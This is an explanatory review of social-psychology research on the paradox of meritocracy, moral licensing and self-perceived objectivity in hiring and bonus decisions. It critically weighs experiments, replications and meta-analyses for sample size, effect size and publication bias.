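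Another student experiment at the same university was meant to test whether having more women on the executive board would weaken the paradox, but it did not find the paradox. Its 255 participants also did a series of managerial tasks, and they showed gender bias in bonuses, promotion recommendations and judgements of past hiring decisions, but the bias did not depend on whether the company paid for merit. A further student experiment there tested whether highly competitive people showed a stronger paradox. It found gender bias in bonuses, promotions, hiring and dismissals, but competitiveness made no difference.

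The null result with 255 participants is evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against a small one. If the experiment divided people evenly between two pay systems and measured bonuses about as precisely as Castilla and Benard did, it would have had a 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in study 1, and about a 60 per cent chance of detecting one as large as in study 3. We would also expect this result if evaluators are biased regardless of what the company says about merit.

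### Experiments on merit in general

The other 29 experiments in the review are less directly relevant to the question. In some, participants unscrambled sentences such as "Effort leads to prosperity", while in others they heard a speech about hard work or placed successful people on a timeline. The outcomes included attitudes towards immigrants and scores in French and maths. Madeira and colleagues conclude that disadvantaged groups fare worse whenever an experiment prompts participants to think about merit, whichever aspect of merit it stresses.

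One experiment by Chatard and colleagues found the opposite of the paradox. They encouraged 55 people to endorse either a moderate or a radical version of the principle that merit should decide. The radical group scored 0.60 standard deviations lower on sexism and was more willing to hire a woman over an equally qualified man. This fits the idea that demanding merit can restrain bias, while describing the system as fair might increase it. But the experiment had no group that read nothing about merit, so we can't tell whether the radical version reduced sexism or the moderate version increased it.

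Experiments by Levy and colleagues suggest that the same message about hard work can increase or reduce support for equality. Participants read a news report saying either that people who work hard succeed or the opposite. Among 10- to 16-year-olds, those who read that hard work leads to success supported equality more than those who read the opposite, while among 18- to 25-year-olds they supported it less. In another experiment, participants who used the idea of hard work to justify inequality then gave less to a homeless shelter than those who only explained what the idea meant. A manager could likewise take "we reward performance" to mean either that anyone can succeed or that people who are behind deserve to be.

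The reviewers had found such inconsistencies in their own experiments, which they say is partly why they began the review. In some experiments, thinking about merit led people to treat a disadvantaged person better, and in others worse. These mixed results are a good reason to doubt any simple summary, including the one in the reviewers' conclusion.

Many of the experiments were also very small. One of the largest effects in the review comes from McCoy and Major, who had women unscramble sentences about merit and then read about a woman who was a victim of sexism. These women saw 3.5 standard deviations less prejudice in the case than women who had unscrambled neutral sentences. The confidence interval runs from 2.1 to 4.9, which implies only about ten people in each group. Experiments this small can detect only very large effects, so those that reach significance tend to overestimate the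 effect.

Unpublished failures would make the exaggeration worse, because a journal is more likely to print a striking result from 20 people than a null one. The reviewers looked for unpublished studies but could include only three, and did not have enough data to test for publication bias. Seventeen of the 33 experiments also did not check whether the text or task had affected what participants thought about merit. A null result in one of those could mean that the message had no effect or that nobody noticed it. The review is therefore a useful list of what researchers have tried, but it doesn't show how large the effect of a merit statement is or whether the published results are typical.

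### A promoted lawyer in Germany

Kelley, Hipp and Protsch (2024), in *Organizational commitments to equality change how people view women's and men's professional success*, found that people viewed women most favourably, relative to men, when the employer stressed performance. Their preregistered experiment analysed the answers of 3,229 people aged 23 to 65 from a random national sample in Germany, over seven times as many people as in Castilla and Benard's three experiments combined.

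Each respondent read about one lawyer in their early thirties, called either Julia or Tobias Müller. The lawyer was married with two children, did work that was "average to good", and had just won a promotion over a similarly qualified rival. The researchers randomly varied whether the employer was committed to performance and uniform assessment standards, to equal opportunities, or to women's advancement. The first is close to a merit statement. Respondents then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how decisive intelligence and effort had been in the promotion and how fair the promotion was.

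Julia scored higher than Tobias on every question and with every type of employer. The table shows her lead in points.

| Employer's commitment | Intelligence | Effort | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance and uniform standards | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Equal opportunities | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Women's advancement | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

All the gaps are significant except those for intelligence and effort in the bottom row. The researchers excluded 967 people who failed a check on whether they had taken in the description. Such exclusions can distort an experiment if one version is easier to misread than another, but the results held when the researchers included these people.

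Respondents gave Tobias's intelligence the least credit, relative to Julia's, at the firm that stressed performance. If talk of merit simply made people readier to act on a stereotype that men are more able, they should have given it the most credit there. The result therefore counts against the broad claim that merit language biases any judgement about employees in favour of men.

Kelley and colleagues think that respondents suspected the performance-minded firm of sexism. A firm that talks about performance may seem to expect its staff to be available day and night, which is harder for mothers. Anyone who believes this will conclude that Julia had to be cleverer and work harder than Tobias to win the same promotion. Bohren and her co-authors proposed the same inference about women with high reputations on a mathematics forum. This reasoning would also explain why Tobias received more credit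 for intelligence at a firm committed to women's advancement, where respondents may have thought that promotion was harder for him.

The researchers did not ask respondents whether they thought the firm was sexist, so this remains a guess. The family details may also have mattered, since a mother of two who is promoted can seem to have overcome more than a father of two. Respondents may have called Julia's promotion fair because they want more women in senior jobs, although that would not explain the higher ratings for her intelligence.

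If the guess is right, it is a problem for the usual account of the paradox. A merit statement can make managers relax only if it reassures them, and these respondents seem to have taken it as a warning. In Castilla and Benard's experiments, by contrast, evaluators favoured the woman when they read the discretion text. The wording that makes people suspicious may vary with the country, the decade, and whether they see the firm from inside or outside.

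The German experiment still does not directly test the paradox, because its respondents explained a decision that the firm had already made. Someone who thinks the firm is biased against women can give Julia full credit for her promotion but, as her manager, pay her less than Tobias. The two tasks can even produce opposite results, because people are more impressed by a woman's success when they think she faced more obstacles, while a manager setting bonuses may add to those obstacles by paying her less.

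Respondents also awarded nothing, and each judged only one person, so they had no reason to trade one employee off against another. Castilla and Benard's participants had to share $1,000 among three. The respondents also did not work for the firm or tick a box to endorse its values. If a merit statement biases managers by making them feel personally fair, there is little reason to expect it to bias members of the public reading about someone else's employer.

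All three texts described an employer with a stated commitment, so the table also can't show whether the commitment to performance increased Julia's lead or the other two reduced it. Kelley and colleagues designed the study to answer the second question, about how equality commitments affect the way people see those who succeed.

### Written reviews with and without a score

Accominotti and Tadmon (2020), in *How the Reification of Merit Breeds Inequality*, varied the performance reviews, not any statement about the company. By "reification" they mean turning a complicated record of someone's work into a simple, seemingly concrete property, such as a score. They wanted to know whether a score leads people to widen the pay gap between good and bad performers, even if it adds no information to the written review.

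The researchers ran a preregistered experiment in which participants divided a $10,000 bonus among three employees in the same junior job. The analysis covers 2,844 people in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each employee had a review of about 500 words, and the reviews were written so that one employee was clearly the best and another the weakest. One group read only these reviews. A second group also saw each employee's rating on a nine-step verbal scale from "unacceptable" to "exceptional", and a third saw the same scale with numbers.

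To match the employees' scores to their written reviews, the researchers first asked separate groups of readers to rate the reviews on the nine-step scale, and then used the average ratings as the scores. The scores therefore did not make anyone look better or worse, on average, than the text alone.

When all three employees were men, participants who saw only the written reviews gave the best performer a bonus of $4,264 and the weakest $2,377, a gap of $1,887. The tick increased the gap to $2,255. About half of the increase came from a larger bonus for the best performer, and the rest from a smaller one for the weakest. With numbers on the scale, the gap grew to $2,488, almost a third more than with no score.

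Accominotti and Tadmon suggest that a score makes the appraisal seem more authoritative and makes people more willing to rank employees at all. Of the participants who had only the written reviews, 4.4 per cent split the money equally, compared with about 2 per cent of those who saw a score. That drop can account for only about $55 of the $368 increase in the gap, so most of the increase must have come from people who were already willing to pay unequally.

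For the effect on authority, the researchers compared people who tend to believe that the world is fair with people who don't. The sceptics' decisions became more unequal when they saw a score, while the believers' decisions hardly changed. But the difference between the two groups was not significant, and only 42 per cent of the participants contacted again answered the follow-up survey that measured this belief.

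Uncertainty is a less psychological explanation that fits the main result just as well. Someone who has read 500 words of mixed praise and criticism may be unsure who did best, and could sensibly stay closer to an equal split. A supervisor's clear verdict removes some of that doubt. The scores matched the average reader's view of the reviews, but each participant also learned from them what that view was. Participants agreed more closely about each employee's bonus when they saw a score, which is consistent with this explanation.

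Both explanations account for why measuring merit widened the gaps between rewards, and neither requires a change in how fair or unprejudiced people thought they were. The three employees were always of the same sex, so no participant compared a man with a woman. The researchers also did not vary whether the company claimed to be fair. A firm could therefore see the gaps between bonuses widen after it adopted performance scores and wrongly conclude that its managers had become more biased.

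The effect can also increase the average difference between men's and women's bonuses. In a hypothetical firm with equal numbers of men and women, half the employees are top performers and half are weak ones. If men make up 60 per cent of the top group and 40 per cent of the weak group, perhaps because supervisors are biased or men get better assignments, the average man's bonus exceeds the average woman's by a fifth of the gap between top and weak performers' bonuses. With the bonuses from the experiment, that difference would be $377 with written reviews alone, $451 with ticks and $498 with numbers. It would arise even though the managers who set the bonuses treated men and women with the same score identically.

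This mechanism can't explain Castilla and Benard's result, since Michael and Patricia had the same score. But it is why researchers using records from real firms need to separate unequal scores from unequal rewards for the same score. Only the second, a performance-reward gap, can show that managers treat a man and a woman with equal scores differently.

In a second version of the experiment, which comes closer to the paradox, Accominotti and Tadmon changed the pronouns so that all three employees were women. Scores widened the pay gap between the best and weakest employees less than they had among men. When participants saw scores, they paid the best man more than the best woman and the weakest man less than the weakest woman. The researchers attribute this to a stereotype that men are more often brilliant or hopeless, while women are closer to the middle.

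The bonuses in Castilla and Benard's study follow a similar pattern. Under the merit statement, a score of 4 gave Michael a larger bonus advantage over a lower-rated man than it did under the discretion text, and gave Patricia a smaller advantage over a lower-rated woman. Perhaps talk of performance, like a visible score, leads people to distinguish more sharply between men than between women. That would favour a man with a 4 over a woman with a 4, the only pairing Castilla and Benard tested.

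The two ideas imply different results for poor performers. If a merit statement releases a general preference for men, a man rated 2 should receive more than a woman rated 2. If it makes people draw sharper distinctions among men, he should receive less than she does. An experiment could test this by adding a man and a woman with equally low ratings to the original bonus task. Accominotti and Tadmon paid their participants $1 each. At that rate, 400 usable answers would cost less than $600, although most respondents would not be managers.

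## Moral credentials and hiring choices

Castilla and Benard took the idea of moral credentials from experiments at Princeton University on hiring. Someone who prefers a man over a woman for a job may worry that choosing him is sexist, or will look sexist. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) proposed that people worry less about this once they have done something that shows they are unprejudiced. The credential makes them more comfortable acting on a preference they already had, much as an acceptable excuse does in the justification-suppression model, but it does not strengthen that preference.

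### The experiments at Princeton

In study 1, a researcher approached 202 students on campus with an anonymous two-page survey. Some of them began by marking five claims about women as right or wrong. In one version, the claims were about "most women", such as that most women need a man to protect them. In another, the same claims were about "some women". Claims about most women are easier to reject, and students rejected an average of 4.15 of the five in the "most" version, compared with 2.49 in the "some" version. A third group read no claims.

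All the students then imagined they ran a small cement company and needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited one sex better on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant sex made no difference and higher numbers meant the job suited men better.

In study 2, 132 students first chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant had the best grades, had attended a prestigious college and had majored in economics. Monin and Miller made this applicant a White woman or a Black man for some students and a White man for the control group. The other four applicants were always White men. Over 83 per cent of the students picked the strongest applicant, so most of those outside the control group chose a woman or a Black man. Half the students then answered the cement question. The other half answered a similar question about a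 police job, in a force where White officers told racist jokes and a Black colleague had quit.

Study 3 used the police job again, with 30 students. For some of them, a second researcher handed out the police question and appeared to know nothing about their earlier choice.

| | People analysed | What earned the credential | Average with it | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 200 | Rejecting sexist claims about "most women" | 4.8 | 4.3 ("some women"), 4.5 (no claims) |
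| Study 2 | 132 | Choosing a woman or a Black man | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Study 3 | 30 | Choosing a Black man | 4.9 (same researcher), 4.8 (new researcher) | 4.2 |

The differences are statistically significant but modest, and even students with a credential stayed within a point of neutral on average. In study 1, only the men reacted. Their average was 5.1 after the "most" claims, compared with 4.4 after the "some" claims and 4.6 after none. The women's averages were all 4.3 or 4.4. Monin and Miller suspect that the claims insulted the women. In study 2, which had no such claims, men and women reacted alike, though only 66 students answered the question about gender.

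Reading the sexist claims might have been enough to make the men more sexist, without giving them a moral credential. To check this, Monin and Miller asked another 39 men to rate how ambiguous each claim was, without saying whether it was right. For these men, the wording of the claims made no difference to their later answer. The effect seems to have depended on students rejecting the claims.

Students in these experiments said which sex or race a job suited, and the stories contained respectable reasons to have a preference. Bradley-Geist, King and colleagues (2010) point out in *Moral Credentialing by Association* that someone might prefer a White recruit for the police job out of concern for how a Black recruit would fare there. The hiring question therefore differs from the decision that Castilla and Benard studied, as nobody chose between a man and a woman with equal ratings after earning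 a credential.

### Whether the later audience had to know

Monin and Miller conclude that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves. In study 3, students' average response was almost the same with the original researcher as with a new one who didn't know about their earlier choice. If students had only wanted to look good to the researcher, that choice should have helped them only with someone who knew about it.

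This conclusion is based on very few people. The comparison between students who stayed with one researcher covered 21 of the 30, so only nine met a second. Given the spread of answers implied by the reported test, an average from nine people has a margin of error of about half a point either way. If the effect had lost most of its strength when the audience changed, the experiment would probably not have detected the drop. Monin and Miller report a significant difference between the control group and the two credential groups combined, but no separate test of the nine.

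Somewhat better evidence comes from another 191 students, who answered the police question after completing questionnaires about their motives for avoiding prejudice. The credential had a clear effect (p < .0005), which was no stronger among students who cared more about what others thought of them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a credential works only by making people look unprejudiced to others, although the researchers could have seen these students' answers to both tasks too.

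### Endorsing Obama

Even a small act, such as circling a photograph, can give someone a moral credential. In February 2008, Effron, Cameron and Monin (2009, *Endorsing Obama licenses favoring Whites*) asked students to circle the photograph of the candidate they would vote for, Barack Obama or John McCain. Half did so before answering the police question and half afterwards. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores meant the job was "better for a White", the 84 Obama supporters averaged 0.55 if they had already endorsed him and 0.17 if they had not yet done so (d = 0.45).

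A second experiment, with 62 people in the analysis, included two comparison groups to test whether seeing a Black politician, or supporting any Democrat, would produce the same shift. One group chose between John Kerry and George W. Bush, who are both White. The other saw Obama and McCain but circled the younger man, so Obama's supporters marked the same man without endorsing him. The averages in these groups were −0.05 and −0.15, compared with 0.50 for students who endorsed Obama.

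Students in the Kerry group gained no moral credential from supporting a Democrat, even though doing so expressed political values that many of them would have associated with racial equality. An endorsement seems to have given students a credential only when it could count as evidence about their attitude to Black people. A merit statement promises to reward performance without mentioning women, so a manager who agrees with it may gain no evidence of being free of sexism.

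In a third experiment, 55 people completed a questionnaire measuring racial prejudice and divided $100,000 between an anti-poverty group in a mostly White neighbourhood and one in a mostly Black neighbourhood. The Black group had recently received a private donation, which gave participants a reason to favour the White one. Among people whose prejudice score was one standard deviation above the average, endorsing Obama rather than Kerry shifted $16,478 to the White group. At the average score, the shift was only $2,555 and could easily be due to chance. At one standard deviation below the average, endorsing Obama shifted $11,368 to the Black group, although this result was not statistically significant (p = .07).

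If this pattern is right, a credential lets people follow their own attitudes. A merit statement that acted as a credential would then increase bias among managers already biased against women, and might reduce it among managers who want women to do well. The average effect on a firm's bonuses would depend on how many managers of each kind the firm had. A sample of 55 is far too small to establish this pattern, but the result is a reason to measure managers' attitudes before showing them a merit statement.

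### Credits and credentials

Psychologists call it moral licensing when people behave less well after doing, or being credited with, something good. Two explanations of why this happens lead to different predictions about how a manager will behave.

According to the credits account, people keep a rough moral balance that good deeds raise and bad deeds lower. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, describe this as a running calculation of moral gains and losses. This calculation would also explain why people who have behaved badly sometimes try to make up for it.

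In the credentials account, an earlier act changes how a later one is interpreted rather than making up for it. Monin and Miller write that a nonsexist act does not allow someone to perform a sexist one "with impunity". It makes an ambiguous act less likely to look sexist, because people assume that they are consistent. In study 2, choosing an applicant who was plainly the best was enough to serve as a credential, even though such a choice is weak evidence of anyone's view of women.

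Participants at ServiceOne ticked agreement with the statement that the company should reward all employees fairly. If doing so gives a manager moral credit, the credit should excuse only minor wrongdoing, because ticking a statement takes little effort. The credit should also run out, so the gap between men's and women's bonuses should be largest in the first bonuses the manager sets and then shrink. The manager could also use the credit to excuse something unrelated, such as a padded expense claim, or to excuse giving a woman a bonus the manager knew was unfair.

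If the tick works as a credential, it could bias every decision that afternoon, but only where the manager has a respectable reason for paying a man more. ServiceOne's reviews supplied such reasons because they criticised the two employees for different things. If the comments had been identical, an unequal bonus would have been much harder to justify. The credentials account predicts that the gap would shrink in that case, while the credits account gives no reason to expect a change. Castilla and Benard used one pair of reviews and one round of bonuses, so their results cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

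The tick could also make the manager fairer. Studies have found that people who agree to a small request are later more willing to agree to a large one, apparently because they want to remain helpful people. Monin and Miller think the outcome depends on how clear the meaning of the later act is. Refusing a plain request for help would make the earlier kindness look insincere, so people stay consistent. But when the later act is open to interpretation, the earlier one can excuse it.

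Donnelly (2024), in the slides *Moral Licensing*, lists other conditions that researchers have proposed, but they lead to conflicting predictions for the tick. Acts that require little sacrifice tend to produce licensing, while those that require more tend to produce consistency. The tick requires no sacrifice, so it should produce licensing. But thinking about one's commitment to a value tends to produce consistency, while thinking about progress towards it tends to produce licensing. Agreeing that a company should be fair looks more like a commitment, which would favour consistency. Donnelly says the conditions are "not well-understood".

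### From the manager's choice to the employer's statement

Students at Princeton earned their credentials through their own choices, whereas a merit statement comes from the employer. Bradley-Geist and her co-authors tested how much this difference matters. They approached White adults in cafés, airports and other public places in Houston and asked some of them to write about an experience with a Black person. One group had to describe a positive experience. Another could choose between a positive and a negative one, and all but one person chose a positive one. A control group wrote nothing.

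People who had chosen to write something positive then rated the police job at 4.29, on a scale where higher numbers favour a White recruit. The average was 3.76 for those told to write something positive and 3.86 for the control group, so writing it under instruction did not act as a credential. The groups had only 15 to 21 people each. In a second experiment, about Hispanic recruits, the job ratings showed no reliable difference, but people who had a free choice did become more tolerant of the officers' prejudice. In a third, Bradley-Geist and colleagues found that offering people an incentive to choose the positive topic weakened the effect.

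The results suggest that requiring managers to sign a code of conduct differs from inviting them to endorse it. Someone who is required to sign has an obvious reason for signing, and so learns nothing about their own virtue. Participants at ServiceOne could leave a value unticked, which is closer to a free choice. But people in the comparison groups had the same choice and also ticked values, so if credentials explain the difference in bonuses, they must have come from the content of the merit statement.

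Without any choice by the manager, the employer's statement could act as a credential only if the manager treated the employer's fairness as evidence of their own. Monin and Miller suggested that people might acquire credentials this way, through group membership, association, or a label someone else gives them, but they tested none of these routes. Maryam Kouchaki later tested the group route in experiments on what she called vicarious licensing, and reported in 2011 that people expressed more prejudice when members of their own group had behaved without prejudice. Kuper and Bott left her experiments out of their analysis because the experiments concern other people's actions, not the participant's own.

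Even if credentials pass from a group to its members, a line in a handbook gives a manager weaker credentials than a colleague's good deed. The manager would have to believe the line, and ServiceOne's merit statement did little to convince its readers. The manager would also have to identify with the company. In another experiment by Bradley-Geist and her co-authors, writing about a Black friend gave people stronger credentials than writing about a Black acquaintance, whether the experience was good or bad. By analogy, a long-serving manager who is proud of the firm should be more susceptible to the effect than a business student who has spent five minutes imagining a job there.

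A label can also have the opposite effect. Monin and Miller cite earlier research in which people who were told they were helpful became more helpful. A manager who hears "we are a fair company" may likewise try to live up to it. A useful experiment would give all managers the same merit statement and vary only whether they read it, sign it on instruction or choose to endorse it. The personal credential would be the likely cause if bias rose only after a free endorsement, but an equal rise in every group would need another explanation.

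People also look for moral credentials when they expect to need them. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) found that participants who expected to turn down a Black job candidate first tried to establish that they were not racist. This makes studies of real managers harder to interpret. If the managers who praise meritocracy most also pay women least, some of them may be praising it because of the decisions they intend to make. Castilla and Benard avoided this problem by using random assignment.

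### Repeating the experiments

Two large projects have repeated Monin and Miller's work, with different results. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated study 1 with 3,134 people from 20 university participant pools and an online panel. The average preference for a man was 4.44 after the "most" claims and 4.31 after the "some" claims. With a sample this large, the difference is highly significant, but Kuper and Bott estimate the effect at only d = 0.15. Men and women reacted alike, so the replication did not reproduce the large effect found among men at Princeton.

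The researchers originally planned to test whether men reacted more than women, and added the test of the overall effect after seeing the combined results. The late addition is a minor concern, because the p-value was below .001 and Monin and Miller had published the prediction 15 years earlier. The effect was significant at only about one site in seven, which is unsurprising because a site with 150 people has roughly a 15 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15.

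A more serious problem is that Ebersole and colleagues dropped the group that read no claims. Students who read about "some women" may have agreed with several sexist statements and then tried to make up for it by saying the cement job suited everyone. The difference between 4.44 and 4.31 could come from their embarrassment rather than from moral credentials. Castilla and Benard's discretion text raises the same problem.

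Study 2 avoids this problem because students in its control group chose a White man and had nothing to make up for. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated it online with 932 Americans. It was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan first and could not later reject the study for a disappointing result. Chambers (2023) recommended the plan in *Revisiting moral licensing*, eleven months before the results appeared.

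The effect was close to zero for the question about race, between 0.02 and 0.08. It went in the opposite direction for gender, between −0.38 and −0.50. People who had first had the chance to hire a woman were less inclined than the control group to favour a man for the later job. The original effect in study 2, calculated from its F value in the same way as the ServiceOne effects, was about 0.44.

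The rating scale makes the gender result harder to interpret. It runs from a strong preference for women to a strong preference for men, and the original analysis treated every step towards men as more prejudiced. By that standard, moving from preferring a woman to having no preference counts as becoming more sexist. In their *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #185*, Xiao and colleagues point out that a preference for women is not obviously more moral than neutrality, and commit to analysing the data with and without people who preferred women. Either way, they found no sign of the licence to favour men that the credentials account predicts. The reversal looks more like consistency, though attitudes to such questions may also have changed since 2001.

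FORRT's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the failed replication by Xiao and colleagues but omits *Many Labs 3*. The two projects tested different credentials, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Rejecting sexist statements may have a small effect on what people say next, while choosing a well-qualified woman has no effect or makes them more favourable to women.

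### Licensing in general

Experiments on hiring are a small part of the research on moral licensing, which also covers cheating, charity and green consumption. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average effect of 0.31. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. The studies averaged about 81 participants, but a study needs about 330 to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

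Small samples and selective publication had probably inflated this average. Kuper and Bott tried to correct for this using a somewhat larger set of studies that Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017) had assembled for *Moral licensing*. They first fixed some mistakes in the data, including an effect of about 0.5 recorded as more than 3 because the original paper had labelled standard errors as standard deviations. This left 76 independent effects, with an average of 0.27.

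Kuper and Bott then applied two corrections. If small, imprecise studies show the largest effects, null results are probably missing, so the first correction fits a line through the data to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. This gave −0.05 (95 per cent interval −0.26 to 0.16). The second estimates how much less likely nonsignificant results are to reach the collection and adjusts for the missing ones. It gave 0.18 (0.06 to 0.29), but this fell to about 0.05 or less when Kuper and Bott assumed, in an unplanned analysis, that journals also favour results just short of significance.

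Values between 0.06 and 0.16 are consistent with both corrections, and the 0.15 from *Many Labs 3* falls in that range. An effect of this size would be small, and an experiment would need about 1,400 people to detect it reliably. It is much smaller than the 0.57 that Castilla and Benard's merit statement produced in study 1, though the two are not strictly comparable because the 0.57 comes from bonuses and the smaller figure from ratings. Still, a good deed that people choose for themselves ought to license more bias than a sentence written by their employer. If credentials contributed to the bonus gap, they probably account for only part of it.

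In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), Blanken and her co-authors also failed to replicate an earlier finding that writing about one's own good qualities makes people less generous. Their three studies had 105, 150 and 940 participants. Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of past moral behavior*, combined 217 effects from 31,242 people and found reliable licensing only when researchers measured bad things people did, rather than good things they failed to do. Underpaying a woman could count as either, depending on whether the manager sees a bonus as owed or as a gift.

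### Being watched

Differences in whether participants were observed may explain some of these failures. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, grouped 115 experiments with 21,770 participants by how visible participants' behaviour was to other people. The average licensing effect was 0.65 where participants answered directly to a researcher or knew that someone would see their responses, 0.27 where others were merely present, and 0.13 where participants were alone. After a correction for publication bias, the effect was still 0.51 in the first group but about zero in the other two.

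Rotella and her colleagues infer that licensing is mainly about reputation. Someone who has just impressed an observer can behave a little worse in front of the same person without losing that person's good opinion. This would explain why online experiments so often show no effect, including Rotella and Barclay's own *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*. It would also fit the near-zero result for race in the online study by Xiao and colleagues, though not the reversal for gender.

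The evidence for the observed group is limited to 11 effects from 546 people, and the corrected estimate has an interval from 0.00 to 0.79. The researchers did not assign experiments to be public or private, so those with an observer may have differed in other ways. Rotella and colleagues also found that licensing was no stronger when the later act was ambiguous. This counts against the credentials account, which depends on ambiguity, but coders judged the ambiguity and participants may have seen the acts differently.

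If licensing depends on an observer, it fits poorly with the original bonus results. Participants at ServiceOne made their decisions on paper, so they are closer to the groups where the corrected effect is about zero. Castilla and Benard also expect the paradox to be strongest in bonuses because colleagues seldom see them. A reputation-based licence should matter more in a hiring panel, where a manager can praise merit and then argue for the male candidate in front of the same people. Those people can also object to a weak argument, so making the decision openly could strengthen both the licence and the restraint on the manager.

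## Feeling objective and choosing men for the job

A moral credential helps only a manager who worries that preferring a man might be sexist. Other managers don't worry about this because they think the man is the better candidate. The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen argued in *"I think it, therefore it's true"* (2007) that these managers discriminate more when they feel objective. People who consider themselves rational tend to assume their beliefs are well founded, so they act on them with less hesitation. If they believe men are better at running a police department, that belief will influence whom they hire.

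Castilla and Benard cite Uhlmann and Cohen's work when suggesting that a merit statement makes managers feel more objective, and that feeling objective makes them more biased. Uhlmann and Cohen tested only whether feeling objective increases bias.

### Four questions about being rational

Uhlmann and Cohen asked participants about their own objectivity in order to make them feel objective. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues later repeated the work and printed the four items in the supplement to *Creative destruction in science* (2020). Participants rate their agreement from 0 to 10 with statements such as "My decisions are rational and objective." Most people agree with statements like this, so by answering they in effect declare themselves objective. A comparison group rates statements about being a morning person or preferring light colours.

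In the second experiment of the 2007 paper, Uhlmann and Cohen also measured how strongly participants believed in gender stereotypes. Men who held such beliefs and had answered the objectivity questions rated a male applicant above a female one. In the third experiment, the researchers brought the stereotype to mind through a task in which participants rearranged jumbled words into sentences. Half the participants received words that included "pink", "Barbie", "nurse" and "gossiped". These participants relied more on the stereotype when they had also answered the objectivity questions.

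The third experiment is better evidence about beliefs because Uhlmann and Cohen randomly assigned the word puzzle as well as the questions. Men who already believe in stereotypes may differ from other men in age or politics, and one of those differences could explain how they reacted.

Tierney and colleagues describe the original samples as small and say the discrimination was clearest among male evaluators who had been thinking about their own objectivity. In Castilla and Benard's bonus experiments, however, the merit statement affected men and women about equally. If feeling objective leads mainly men to act on their biases, it can't fully explain those results.

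*Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* reports that a repeat of the second experiment in Japan, with male university students, also found no significant effects. Stereotypes about women at work may differ between Japan and the United States, so this result is weaker evidence against the original finding than a failed repeat in the United States would be.

### A fairness norm that changed reasons but not choices

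Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014), in *Age-based hiring discrimination as a function of equity norms and self-perceived objectivity*, tested the idea on age discrimination. Participants judged a young or an old applicant for a job associated with youth. Before or after this, they filled in a questionnaire meant to make them see themselves as objective or as biased. They agreed that they were objective and tended to disagree that they were biased, which shows how hard it is to make people doubt their own judgement.

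The researchers also tested equity norms, which tell people that they ought to treat applicants fairly. These norms resemble a merit statement phrased as an instruction. They made no difference to people who already thought of themselves as objective, who still preferred the younger applicant. But when explaining their choice, participants given the norms said that expertise had mattered more to them and age less.

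Lindner and colleagues found no increase in bias in this group, but that is not strong evidence against the paradox of meritocracy. If fairness messages increase bias by making people feel objective, they should have little effect on people who already feel objective. The result is more worrying for a firm that asks managers to explain their decisions in writing, because the explanations may become fairer while the decisions stay the same.

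### Redefining the job to suit the man

Evaluators can discriminate against a woman without thinking less of her record. In *Constructed criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen proposed that evaluators can accept her strengths and weaknesses as described but change their minds about which strengths the job needs.

In their first experiment, participants imagined being the newly elected mayor of a town with rising crime and a corrupt police department. Each judged one applicant for police chief, named either Brian or Karen. One version of the applicant was streetwise, with 15 years as an officer in the town and many arrests, but had only a two-year degree and spoke badly in public. The other was educated, with a law degree and 20 years as an administrator, but had spent only three years on the street.

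Participants rated how streetwise and how educated the applicant was, and then how important each quality was for a police chief. Karen and Brian received similar ratings for both qualities, but participants rated a strength as more important when Brian had it, and did not do the same for Karen.

Changing how much each quality counts can decide who gets the job. Suppose Brian and Karen have identical records, with 9 for street skills and 4 for education. If both qualities count equally, each applicant averages 6.5. An evaluator who makes street skills 60 per cent of the total because Brian has them gives him 7.0, while another who weights the two equally gives Karen 6.5. Each evaluator could honestly defend the decision, since both sets of weights are reasonable for a police chief. Researchers can see the bias only by comparing many evaluators.

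In the 2005 studies, participants who shifted the criteria towards the man also considered themselves more objective. This is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction. Confidence in their objectivity may make people less careful about their criteria, and having found a good reason for a choice may also make them feel objective.

The idea fits the bonus experiments well. In its merit statement, ServiceOne promised to reward performance but didn't define it, and the reviews praised one employee for solving problems quickly and the other for detailed proposals. Castilla and Benard fixed the overall scores but not the importance of each strength, so a participant could decide that speed mattered more when Michael was the fast one. Researchers repeating the study could ask participants to rate the importance of speed, budgets and proposals, then check whether the merit statement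 makes those ratings depend more on which employee is the man.

### Committing to criteria in advance

If evaluators favour men by adjusting the criteria, fixing the criteria early should stop them. Uhlmann and Cohen tested this in the last experiment of their 2005 paper. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the preference for the man disappeared. This is evidence that the shifting criteria helped to cause the discrimination and were not just an excuse people thought of afterwards.

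The best later evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Ebersole asked parents and people who expected to become parents to judge two studies of whether home care or day care is better for children. One study had assigned children to a type of care at random, and the other had used statistical matching, which compares children with similar recorded characteristics. People tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs, unless they had said which method was more valid before seeing the results.

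The reanalysis also compared beliefs with wishes. Some participants believed that home care was better but used day care or planned to, so they had a reason to hope that the research would favour day care. They still judged the methods according to what they believed. If hiring works the same way, expecting a man to do the job better can be enough to make an evaluator adjust the criteria in his favour, even without wanting him to get it.

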